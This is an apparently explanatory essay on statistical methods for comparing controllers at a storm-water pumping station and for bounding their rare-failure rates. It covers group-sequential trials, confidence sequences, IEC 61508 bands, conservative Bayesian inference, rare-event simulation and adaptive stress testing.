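A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and sets a limit for each, keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%. *Sequential Analysis* gives the limits for three looks as multiples of the standard error. The Pocock version uses 2.289 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts at 3.471 and drops to 2.454 and then 2.004, which is close to the 1.96 used in an ordinary test.

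For a trial of 72 independent pairs at the pumping station, these multiples correspond to the following leads in percentage points. The operator would add any margin for the cost of changing controllers.

| Pairs so far | Single ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| 48 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 72 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

O'Brien–Fleming suits a plant better in most cases. It stops the trial early only for a very large difference, and it loses almost no power compared with a trial analysed only once, at the end. Pocock stops sooner if the difference is moderately large, but the trial must be planned to run longer to achieve the same power.

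Both versions assume normally distributed data and that each group of observations is independent of the one before. Perini and colleagues adjust their limits with the effective sample size. They checked the method on about 2,000 of Meta's online experiments, where it cut the average duration from 14 days to about 8. The time saved depends on how large the real differences are. They allowed a 10% false alarm rate, which is lenient for a decision about a pumping station.

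Their design also stops a trial when the challenger has little chance of succeeding, which at a plant would leave more days for testing other candidates. If staff continue the trial anyway, the challenger gets extra chances to win by luck, and the calculated false-alarm rate no longer applies. Early stopping also increases the usual overestimate of the winner's saving.

Operators who want to look at the results whenever they like can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of intervals that are all valid together over an unlimited time. There is a 95% chance that every interval in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true saving, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing it at one sample size fixed in advance.

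Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a version that is easy to compute. After t paired differences with average m and sample standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± s · √[ (2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²)) · ln( √(tρ² + 1) / α ) ]

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and ρ is a positive constant that determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. The operator must choose ρ before seeing the data. With ρ = 0.34 and a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval extends 10.3 points either way after 15 pairs, 4.3 after 71 and 2.8 after 180. These intervals are considerably wider than ordinary ones, which would extend 6.1, 2.8 and 1.8 points, because they allow the operator to look at the data at any time.

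The formula is a large-sample approximation that assumes the differences are independent and identically distributed, without extremely heavy tails. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give a version for averages that change over time. This version doesn't remove the problem of autocorrelation, because it estimates the average of each day's expected difference given the days before, which may differ from the lasting saving. An operator can instead average the differences over blocks of ten pairs. With a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 between single pairs, the correlation between neighbouring blocks is below 0.1. But 212 pairs give only 21 blocks, which is rather few for a large-sample formula.

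Perini and colleagues argue that methods without an end date are too conservative when there is a firm deadline, because they reserve part of the permitted error for looks that will never happen. They leave a direct comparison to later work, but the argument is sound. A plant's annual budget meeting sets a deadline, so a group-sequential design with two or three looks is usually the better choice there.

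### A dry season says nothing about storms

These calculations help only if the trial covers the conditions that matter. Forty-five pairs of dry summer days can measure the cost of dry-weather pumping to within a few points, but they don't show how the controllers handle a storm. Another dry month would only make the dry-weather estimate more precise.

Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, trained a controller that adjusts the supply air temperature in a large campus building every half hour. They used three months of records, evaluated the controller on one further week, then moved the window forward by a week and retrained. Over 31 weeks, they compared this controller with one they did not retrain and with the building's existing rules. They ran the evaluation in a model fitted to the building's records,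 not in the building itself.

The static controller used 12.81% less cooling energy than the rules, and the relearned one used 12.61% less, so a ranking based on cooling would have put the static controller slightly ahead. But the static controller was last trained in warm weather, and it kept the supply air too cool when the weather turned cold. It used 54.88% more heating energy than the rules, while the relearned controller used 7.19% less.

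The heating percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The relearned controller saved about 112,000 British thermal units of heating a week, and the static one wasted about 161,000. If both percentages referred to the same weekly total, the waste would be about 10%. Naug and colleagues may have averaged weekly percentages, which gives a mild week with very little heating as much weight as a cold one. A static controller trained on a full year of data would also have been a stronger baseline than one whose latest training data came from warm weather. Even so, the direction of the result is convincing, and a station that has operated only through a dry summer has the same gap in its evidence.

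Weekly relearning did not fully prevent the problem. When the cold arrived on 12 October, both controllers initially handled it badly. The one that relearned weekly recovered only after its next training, which included the first cold days. A delay of a few days is acceptable when only office comfort is at stake, but not when a storm can flood a street in 25 minutes.

The operator should therefore plan a comparison by the number of storm days as well as the number of pairs. If the plan calls for 12 storm days per controller and only five have occurred by the review date, the operator can postpone the conclusion about storms. A group-sequential design allows this if it uses an alpha-spending function to recalculate the limits when a look happens earlier or later than planned. The operator may delay a look to wait for more storms, but must not move it because of the results so far, such as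 when the preferred controller is behind.

### Events that should not wait for the calendar

Naug and colleagues retrained weekly in their experiment, but write that a fall in performance, such as a continuing decline in average reward, should generally trigger relearning. At the pumping station, a wet month raises costs under any controller, so before acting on a decline, the operator should compare the current controller's costs with what the other candidates would have cost in the same weather.

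| Event | Immediate response | Use of earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| New pump or other major equipment | Update the models and repeat the tests before activation | Start a new energy comparison |
| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | Compare old and new readings, and replay them through each controller | Keep the results if the readings can be corrected |
| Retrained controller | Treat it as a new candidate, starting in shadow mode | Leave them with the old version, along with its failure record |
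| Breach of a hard limit | Switch to the fallback and investigate | Keep the breach in the controller's record |
| Inputs outside the training range | Switch to the fallback while they last | Keep the results for conditions within the range |

A sensor change is easy to overlook because the pumps and software stay the same. If a new level sensor reads 10 centimetres too low, every controller keeps the tank 10 centimetres fuller than before and uses less energy. A controller that happens to run more often after the replacement then appears more efficient.

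Checking the range of each input separately can also miss new combinations of inputs. The learned controller may have trained on heavy rain with three working pumps and on dry weather with two, but never on heavy rain with two. In that last case, every measurement would still be within its usual range. Engineers should therefore list the combinations that matter and check how often each occurred in training.

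Only some events justify a new five-month trial. If engineers replace a worn pump with an identical one, a few days of measurements may be enough to show that its flow and power match the old pump's. If they install a pump of a different size, all four candidates need new settings, and the old ranking is of little use.

### Withdraw at once, promote slowly

An asymmetric rule stops a controller as soon as there is serious evidence of danger, but requires a long comparison before a new controller can take over. The argument for this rule is that stopping a controller needlessly costs far less than a flooded district. At a station that spends €2 million a year on electricity, stopping a learned controller that saves 6% loses about €2,300 a week. CISA also warns that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

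The rule becomes expensive if every stopped controller has to requalify from the beginning. A false alarm followed by a 142-day comparison costs about €47,000 in lost savings, so staff have a reason to hesitate before stopping the controller. Switching can also be dangerous if the fallback controller takes over a nearly full tank during a storm. If the rule applies only to learned controllers, a conventional controller can stay in service even when it is more dangerous than the learned one.

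These objections justify limiting the rule, but not abandoning it. A controller of any kind should be withdrawn immediately after a breach, a fault or inputs that it has never handled. After a bad month for energy use, the decision to withdraw it should wait for the planned comparison. If an investigation finds that a stuck sensor caused the alarm, the same version can return once engineers have repaired the sensor and the controller has passed a short check. A version that engineers had to modify starts again as a new candidate.

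The cooling system of Ali and colleagues has the opposite asymmetry. Its software can promote a controller from shadow mode after only five hours if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, although a unit must also have "live" status before its valve will move. The software demotes a controller automatically only when the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. Mistakes have mild consequences in a hotel room, but five hours in shadow mode is far too short for promotion at a storm-water station.

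### A schedule for the pumping station

A yearly comparison between the incumbent and one challenger is a reasonable starting point. It covers every season and yields about 180 pairs of days. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, these are equivalent to about 60 independent pairs, which gives the operator roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a real 4% saving. Four candidates taking turns would halve the number of pairs, so the operator can use simulation to choose the one challenger. Engineers leave both controllers unchanged for the year, and the operator plans one interim analysis after the wet season.

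Repeating the comparison also costs money. If one controller is 4% cheaper, using the other on half the days adds €40,000 a year at the €2 million station. Once a comparison has clearly shown which controller is cheaper, and while nothing important has changed, the operator can use the more expensive one on just one randomly chosen day in ten. That costs about €8,000 a year and still provides about 36 days to pair with similar days under the cheaper controller. If those pairs are independent, the operator can detect a difference of about 6% four times out of five, which is enough to notice a large shift in the ranking and bring the next full comparison forward.

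## What can a clean record say about rare failures?

In the 240-day trial at the pumping station, the tank stayed below 4.0 metres under all four candidates, so the operator ranked them by energy use. But each candidate ran for only 60 days, and a controller that floods the streets once every 20 days on average has a 5% chance of running that long without a flood. Nobody at the station would believe that MPC causes floods that often, but they would be relying on what they know about pumps and storms, because 60 clean days hardly rule it out.

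### The bound for zero failures

If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

If a controller runs for a time T without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3/T, because at any higher rate a clean record of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. T includes only operating time in which a failure could have been observed. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives the same rule, saying that 95% confidence in a rate of one failure per 10^X hours takes 3 × 10^X hours without a failure.

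One year is 8,760 hours, so a clean year gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3.4 in 10,000 per hour, or about one failure every four months. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 per hour takes about 34 clean years. Showing that a controller floods the district less than once a century takes 300 clean years. The true rate may be far below these limits.

An operator with 34 similar stations could collect 34 years of exposure in one year if all the stations ran the same version of the controller in similar conditions and their failures were independent. If the year's only severe storm crosses all 34 districts, the operator has 34 observations of one storm, which are much less informative than observations of 34 different storms.

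### The bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The IEC, which publishes the standard, describes the bands as targets for a safety function allocated to a safety-related system. At the pumping station, the bands would apply to the float switch but not to an ordinary controller.

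The bands limit dangerous failures per hour for functions that act continuously or more than once a year, and failures per demand for functions needed at most once a year, according to a table from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The table below adds the clean record needed for 95% confidence that failures are below the upper limit of each band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean years needed | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed |
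|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

One year without a failure is 34 times too short to support a claim of even 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the upper end of SIL 1. That is also the lowest rate HSE accepts in claims about ordinary control systems, and a few clean years in service can't support it.

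If the float switch fails on one demand in a hundred, as in the earlier example, it is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. It is easier to test than a controller because engineers can lift the float by hand 300 times in a few days, but they can't produce 300 severe storms. They would still have to repeat the float test as the switch ages.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, while another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The difficulty is clear from the 34,200 years in the table.

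### Butler and Finelli on testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, gives the classic argument against using tests to prove very high reliability. It considers a computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testing one computer would take over a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 computers at once would still take 114 years.

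Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, including reliability-growth models, which use a program's history of failures and repairs to predict its failure rate after the latest repair. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

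The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The combination would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Experiments can expose this problem in programs that fail fairly often, but ruling it out for very reliable programs would take as long as testing the whole system.

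Most plants don't need aircraft-level reliability. One flood a century is about one per million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Their million-year figure therefore doesn't apply to the pumping station, but an operator can't collect the 300 failure-free years needed to support a once-a-century claim either.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The pumping station's controller makes one decision every five minutes, so it makes about 3.6 million decisions in 34 years. A computer that tests ten decisions a second could test them all in just over four days. Their calculation treats each input as a separate trial, but a pump controller's decisions affect its next measurements, so the accelerated test needs an accurate simulation of the tank.

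### Littlewood and Strigini on belief

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, much as Jiang and Yang did with success rates, the probability that a system with t₀ clean hours will run for a further t hours without failure is

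R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore 1/2, and the chance of ten more is 1/11.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. No operator would activate a controller while thinking that a failure every hour was as likely as one every century. So they also calculated what an observer would need to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system's median time to failure is a million hours. In one example, the observer already gives the system a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test raises that only to 50%.

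A supplier's successes elsewhere do not give an operator a strong prior for a new installation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, after n successes in n similar projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a learned controller with ten trouble-free installations, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Even that figure applies only if the new plant resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini write that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

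Removing faults as they appear also helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They suggest designing plants that don't depend on extremely reliable software, which is one reason for keeping protection separate from control.

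### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a clean record is too short to support a claim alone, assessors can combine it with other evidence. A standard Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates, and assessors rarely have grounds for one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed, requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some goal. The assessor then calculates the least favourable conclusion from all the priors consistent with that statement.

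Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply CBI to self-driving cars. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After n miles or hours without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

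C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

In the worst case behind this formula, a system either barely meets the goal or is barely worse than p. These two kinds of system are the hardest to tell apart by testing.

Zhao and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence for θ, the assessor's confidence in the car before road testing: verification of safety subsystems, simulation, the quality of development, and the share of similar systems that proved sound in long use. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A classical test needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

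The same formula works for the pumping station. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 per hour, and the engineering goal is 1 in 10 million.

| Prior confidence that the station meets the goal | Clean years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 90% | 8.6 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test, and one who starts at 50% saves no testing compared with the classical method. Critics can fairly object that the conclusion depends largely on the prior. Defenders of CBI can reply that it removes assumptions that assessors would otherwise add for mathematical convenience, and that it states the prior belief as a number others can challenge. That is an advantage, but the number may still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues themselves write that more research is needed on how to support strong enough prior beliefs.

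A prior is hard to support for a trained network, because engineers can't verify the network the way they verify a short set of rules. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest basing the prior on simpler safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. At the pumping station, that means the float switch. The switch protects the station whichever candidate is running, so evidence about it can help justify activation but doesn't show which controller is safest.

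CBI also never supports a failure rate below ε, however long the clean record. Failures count heavily against the system. In an example with 43 fatalities, CBI with a 90% prior required 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is worst-case for one question, such as whether the rate is below p, can give an optimistic answer to another, such as the average rate.

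In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A pumping station's log should likewise show whether the controller pumped too much or too little, because only pumping too little floods the streets.

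CBI can be more useful for claims about a short period ahead than for permanent ones. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a system enters service in stages. At each stage, assessors calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance that the system will get through a limited future period without failure. Operation without failure then tightens the prediction. This would suit a learned controller that starts on dry days with limited authority, as long as the later stages don't introduce new conditions.

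### Why ranking is harder than bounding

An operator can use a clean record to put an upper limit on one controller's failure rate, but needs to observe many failures to rank two controllers by that rate.

Suppose controller A fails once in ten years and controller B once in five, and both run for the same length of time. Each failure then has a probability of 2/3 of being B's, compared with 1/2 if the controllers were equally reliable. With the 5% test level and 80% power used for the energy comparison, the number of failures needed to tell 2/3 from 1/2 is

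N = ( (1.96 · √(1/2 · 1/2) + 0.84 · √(2/3 · 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2) )² ≈ 68

Together the two controllers fail 0.3 times a year. Collecting 68 failures would take about 227 years if both run side by side at similar stations, and about 450 years if they take turns at one station.

It takes fewer failures to tell two systems apart when their failure rates differ more. In an example by Butler and Finelli, three failures are enough to distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. If the test stops at the first failure, the risk of accepting the bad system rises above 50%. A good controller that fails once a century would take 300 years on average to fail three times.

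Suppose instead that every failure happens under the same controller. Five failures would still not be significant at the 5% level, because if two controllers were equally reliable, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all five happened under the same one. The operator would need six, but nobody would let a controller flood a district six times to settle a ranking. If no candidate has a breach, the operator still can't conclude that they are equally safe.

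### What retraining does to the record

A retrained controller counts as a new candidate, but operators may want to apply the old version's clean record to it if they believe it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old record can contribute. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles from their earlier example. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

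The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor no longer has 90% prior confidence that the car meets the engineering goal, only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the pumping station's operator had completed the 8.6 clean years in the table and was 99% confident that a retrained controller was no worse, the controller would need about 2.4 more clean years. At 80% confidence it would need about 22, and both periods are too long for a controller that is retrained monthly.

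Engineers can support the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one by running both through the same large set of simulated storms. But it is hard to justify 99% confidence in that belief with such a test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty repair can increase unreliability without limit, and retraining may change a controller's behaviour in many states at once.

A change of season raises the same problem even if the controller doesn't change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in one city. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's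 confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, but many more would add little.

In that example, the harder season came first. An operator who activates a controller in a dry summer has no grounds to assume that the next season will be no worse, so the calculation doesn't justify applying the summer record to the autumn storms.

### Lower average costs and worse storms

A controller that saves money almost every day can still cost more overall if it makes rare failures more frequent. In the earlier float-switch example, a learned controller that kept the tank fuller raised the frequency of unprotected events from once in 1,000 years to once in 100. If each event causes €5 million of damage, the expected damage rises by €45,000 a year, while a 6% energy saving at a station with a €200,000 annual electricity bill is worth €12,000.

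In 99 years out of 100, though, the operator sees only the €12,000 saving. An on/off trial would correctly show that the controller uses less energy, and longer trials would show it more convincingly, but the extra floods would almost certainly be missing from the data. Engineers should therefore check whether the savings come from keeping the tank fuller before they treat them as good news.

### The conditions missing from the record

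The zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, but a storm-water tank is much more likely to overflow in a downpour than on a dry afternoon. As in the energy comparison, the operator should therefore count storms too. If a clean year contained 12 severe storms, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per storm is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

A controller that floods the district in one severe storm out of five could quite easily have such a record.

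Some dangerous conditions may not occur at all in the record. If no storm arrived while a pump was out of service, the exposure to that combination is zero, and the upper limit on the controller's probability of failure under it is 100%. Hours within one storm are also not independent trials, since a controller that copes with the first hour of steady rain will probably cope with the second. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to outcomes that may depend on each other. This can correct an overconfident calculation, but it adds no evidence about conditions missing from the record.

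### Near misses as a substitute

Operators can compare controllers by counting near misses instead of waiting for floods. At the station, a near miss might be a storm in which the level passes 3.6 metres. If one controller has 10 of these a year and another has 20, running both side by side produces the 68 events needed to tell them apart in 2.3 years. The operator can then rank the controllers by near misses, but this ranks them by safety only if the controller with fewer near misses is also less likely to allow a flood.

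Self-driving cars show why the relation can fail. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues agree that studying these events can reveal flaws before they cause accidents, but argue that the disengagement rate doesn't measure safety. Some drivers take over unnecessarily, and some dangerous situations go unnoticed and end well by luck. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention or trust it more, so the rate can fall while the danger stays the same. Reporting the rate also gives companies an incentive to lower it rather than improve safety.

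The same doubts apply to counts of manual interventions. Yokogawa reports far fewer at the Fadhili plant, which may well mean that the controllers work better. It could also mean that operators have become more willing to leave the controllers alone. A downward trend also doesn't guarantee that the latest version, which is the one that matters, is more reliable. Zhao and colleagues note that reliability can improve on average over many updates even if one update makes it worse.

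The tank level is a better indicator than interventions because it doesn't depend on an operator's judgment. It also measures how close each storm came to a flood. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses such measurements to estimate the probability of levels that nobody has yet seen. For a sufficiently high threshold u, the probability that the level X exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u at all, is approximately

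P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, very large excesses are more common. If ξ is negative, the level has an upper limit.

Suppose the level passes 3.0 metres in 20 storms a year, by 15 centimetres on average, and the operator has two years of data. The estimated frequency of floods at 4.0 metres depends heavily on ξ:

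| Shape ξ | Estimated frequency of floods |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | never, because the maximum is 3.9 metres |
| 0 | once in 39 years |
| 0.2 | once in 7 years |

With 40 storms, the standard error of ξ is about 0.16, so the data can't reliably distinguish these three cases. More storms would narrow the range. The method is also much more dependable when the highest recorded level is close to the limit.

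Extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces both moderate and extreme levels. At the station it doesn't, because the float switch starts all three pumps at 3.8 metres. Levels recorded below that point reflect how the controller behaves, while the last 20 centimetres depend on the switch and on whether the pumps can keep up. At Alcântara, the diversion at 7.2 metres changes the process in a similar way just below the overflow level.

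Faults inside the controller are an even harder case. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can often test a mechanical structure under extra load and infer how it will behave under normal load, because its response changes gradually and the source of stress is known. But software failures usually result from particular combinations of events. A learned controller might keep the level below 3.2 metres in every recorded storm, with no near misses to extrapolate from, then switch off all three pumps when a sensor freezes during heavy rain.

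Operators should still record the peak level in every storm, along with the rainfall and the number of working pumps. If peaks in storms of similar size rise after an update, operators have good reason to stop the new version before it causes a flood. If peaks fall, the controller is probably handling ordinary storms better, but engineers have to test separately how it responds to a frozen sensor.

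## Can simulated emergencies or mathematical proof fill the gap?

An operator who can't collect 300 flood-free years of evidence can instead simulate storms and faults that have never occurred at the station, or try to prove that no storm within stated bounds leads to a flood. Both methods can use the real controller's software, but they rely on models of the tank, the pumps and the rain.

### Counting simulated floods

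The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, draws storms at random from a probability model of rain and equipment faults, runs the controller through each one and counts the floods. If a storm causes a flood with probability p, the estimate of p from n storms has a relative standard error of

√( (1 − p) / (n · p) )

If the probability p that a storm ends in a flood is one in a million, estimating p with an error of 10% takes about 100 million storms, of which about 100 end in a flood. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10 billion storms, the figure that *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives.

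If one storm takes a second to simulate, 100 million storms take about three years on one processor, or 12 days on 100 processors. That is practical for a station with one tank and three pumps. Engineers may also only need to estimate a less extreme flood rate. With 12 severe storms a year, one flood in 1,000 years equals one flood in 12,000 storms, and engineers can estimate that rate to within 10% from 1.2 million runs. More efficient methods matter most for large plants, where a single run may take minutes.

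Simulation also produces enough failures to rank controllers by safety, though the ranking applies only to the simulated station. Telling apart a controller that floods the district once in ten years from one that floods it once in five takes 227 years of operation. That is about 2,700 simulated storms for each controller, or an hour and a half of computing in total.

### Importance sampling, and how it can miss a failure

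Importance sampling makes floods common in the simulation and then corrects the count. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, present it as one of the main remedies for the inefficiency of plain simulation. Engineers draw conditions x from a distribution h that they choose, instead of from the realistic distribution f, and estimate the flood probability as

p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / h(xᵢ)

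where I(xᵢ) is 1 if storm i causes a flood and 0 otherwise. The weights work like those in off-policy evaluation, but here engineers can generate whatever data they need.

Suppose that floods at the pumping station depend on one number, X, the amount by which a storm's rain exceeds the forecast, in standard deviations. X has a standard normal distribution, and the tank overflows if X is above 4.75, about once in a million storms. Engineers draw X from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead, so that half of the simulated storms cause a flood. The weight of a storm is then

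f(x) / h(x) = e^(−4.75x + 11.28)

which is about 0.000013 for a storm exactly at the threshold and less for heavier ones. With this distribution, about 540 storms give the same 10% accuracy as 100 million plain runs.

Suppose the learned controller has a second weakness. When the forecast is much too high, it pumps the tank so low that the pumps draw in air and trip, and they are still off when the rain arrives. This happens if X is below −4, about once in 32,000 storms. The true flood probability is therefore about 32 times the estimate. But a draw from the engineers' distribution has only about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of falling below −4, so the 540 storms will not include one. The calculated error is still about 10%, and the engineers cannot tell from the results that the estimate is wrong.

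Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result for failures at both ends of a normal distribution. The usual validity condition, given in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011), is that h must be above zero wherever a failure is possible, but this doesn't prevent the problem. The engineers' distribution meets the condition, and their estimator is correct on average, but only because a storm that almost never appears would have a weight of at least 14 trillion.

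Sampling around both thresholds would solve the problem if engineers knew about both. If they don't, they can draw extreme values more often. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on a two-variable problem with three separate failure regions. A sampler that rarely drew extreme values missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while one with heavier tails was more likely to find it. The researchers could recognise the bias because they had the answer from 100 million plain runs, which few engineers with a slow simulator could complete. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) warns that finding every important region may require a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many variables.

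Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of its exact value. They use a first batch of simulations to train a classifier that marks out a region containing every failure, then estimate the probability of that larger region. A poor classifier makes the bound too high, which is the safer kind of error. However, the guarantee requires that raising any input never turns a failure into a success. The pumping station doesn't meet this condition, because the tank overflows at low and high values of X but not in between.

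### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, one form of this method, as a sequence of nested events that ends with the failure.

Suppose one storm in ten lifts the tank above 3.0 metres, one in ten of those continues past 3.2, and so on in steps of 20 centimetres up to 4.0. The flood probability is the product of the six fractions, again one in a million. Engineers first simulate 5,400 storms, and about 540 reach 3.0 metres. They save the station's state when each of these storms reaches that level, then start 5,400 new runs from the saved states with fresh random rain. About 540 of these reach 3.2 metres, and the engineers repeat the procedure for each remaining level. If the restarted runs were independent,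 the error would again be about 10%, after 32,400 runs in total.

Unlike extreme-value extrapolation from recorded levels, splitting accounts for the float switch at 3.8 metres, because it simulates the switch's operation. But it can miss a failure mode. Suppose the level sensor is already frozen at the start of one storm in 100,000, and the learned controller then always floods the district. The first 5,400 storms will probably include no frozen sensor, and every later run starts from a state in which the sensor works. The estimate stays at one in a million, although the true figure is about eleven times higher. Arief and colleagues warn that both splitting and methods that automatically adjust the sampling distribution can produce such underestimates without detection. Engineers should therefore simulate each known fault separately and multiply each result by the probability of that fault.

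### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method, which they developed with Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulation. At the pumping station it could choose, every five minutes, how hard it rains and whether a pump trips. Its reward has three parts:

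- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a flood
- a penalty if it doesn't, equal to the distance between the peak level and 4.0 metres.

The penalty guides the program towards a flood before it has found one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in a flood, the most probable one gets the highest reward. If a flood can result either from a one-in-100,000 storm or from a one-in-ten storm combined with a one-in-1,000 pump trip, a successful search returns the second, which has a probability of one in 10,000. Without the probabilities, the program could trip all three pumps in the heaviest storm, and the engineers would learn nothing new.

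Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They had only the compiled software and couldn't see its internal state, so their program controlled the simulation through its random-number seeds. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to the first instruction. In others, a pilot first did the opposite of what the system instructed, which Lee and colleagues consider unusual. In the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the program had missed one.

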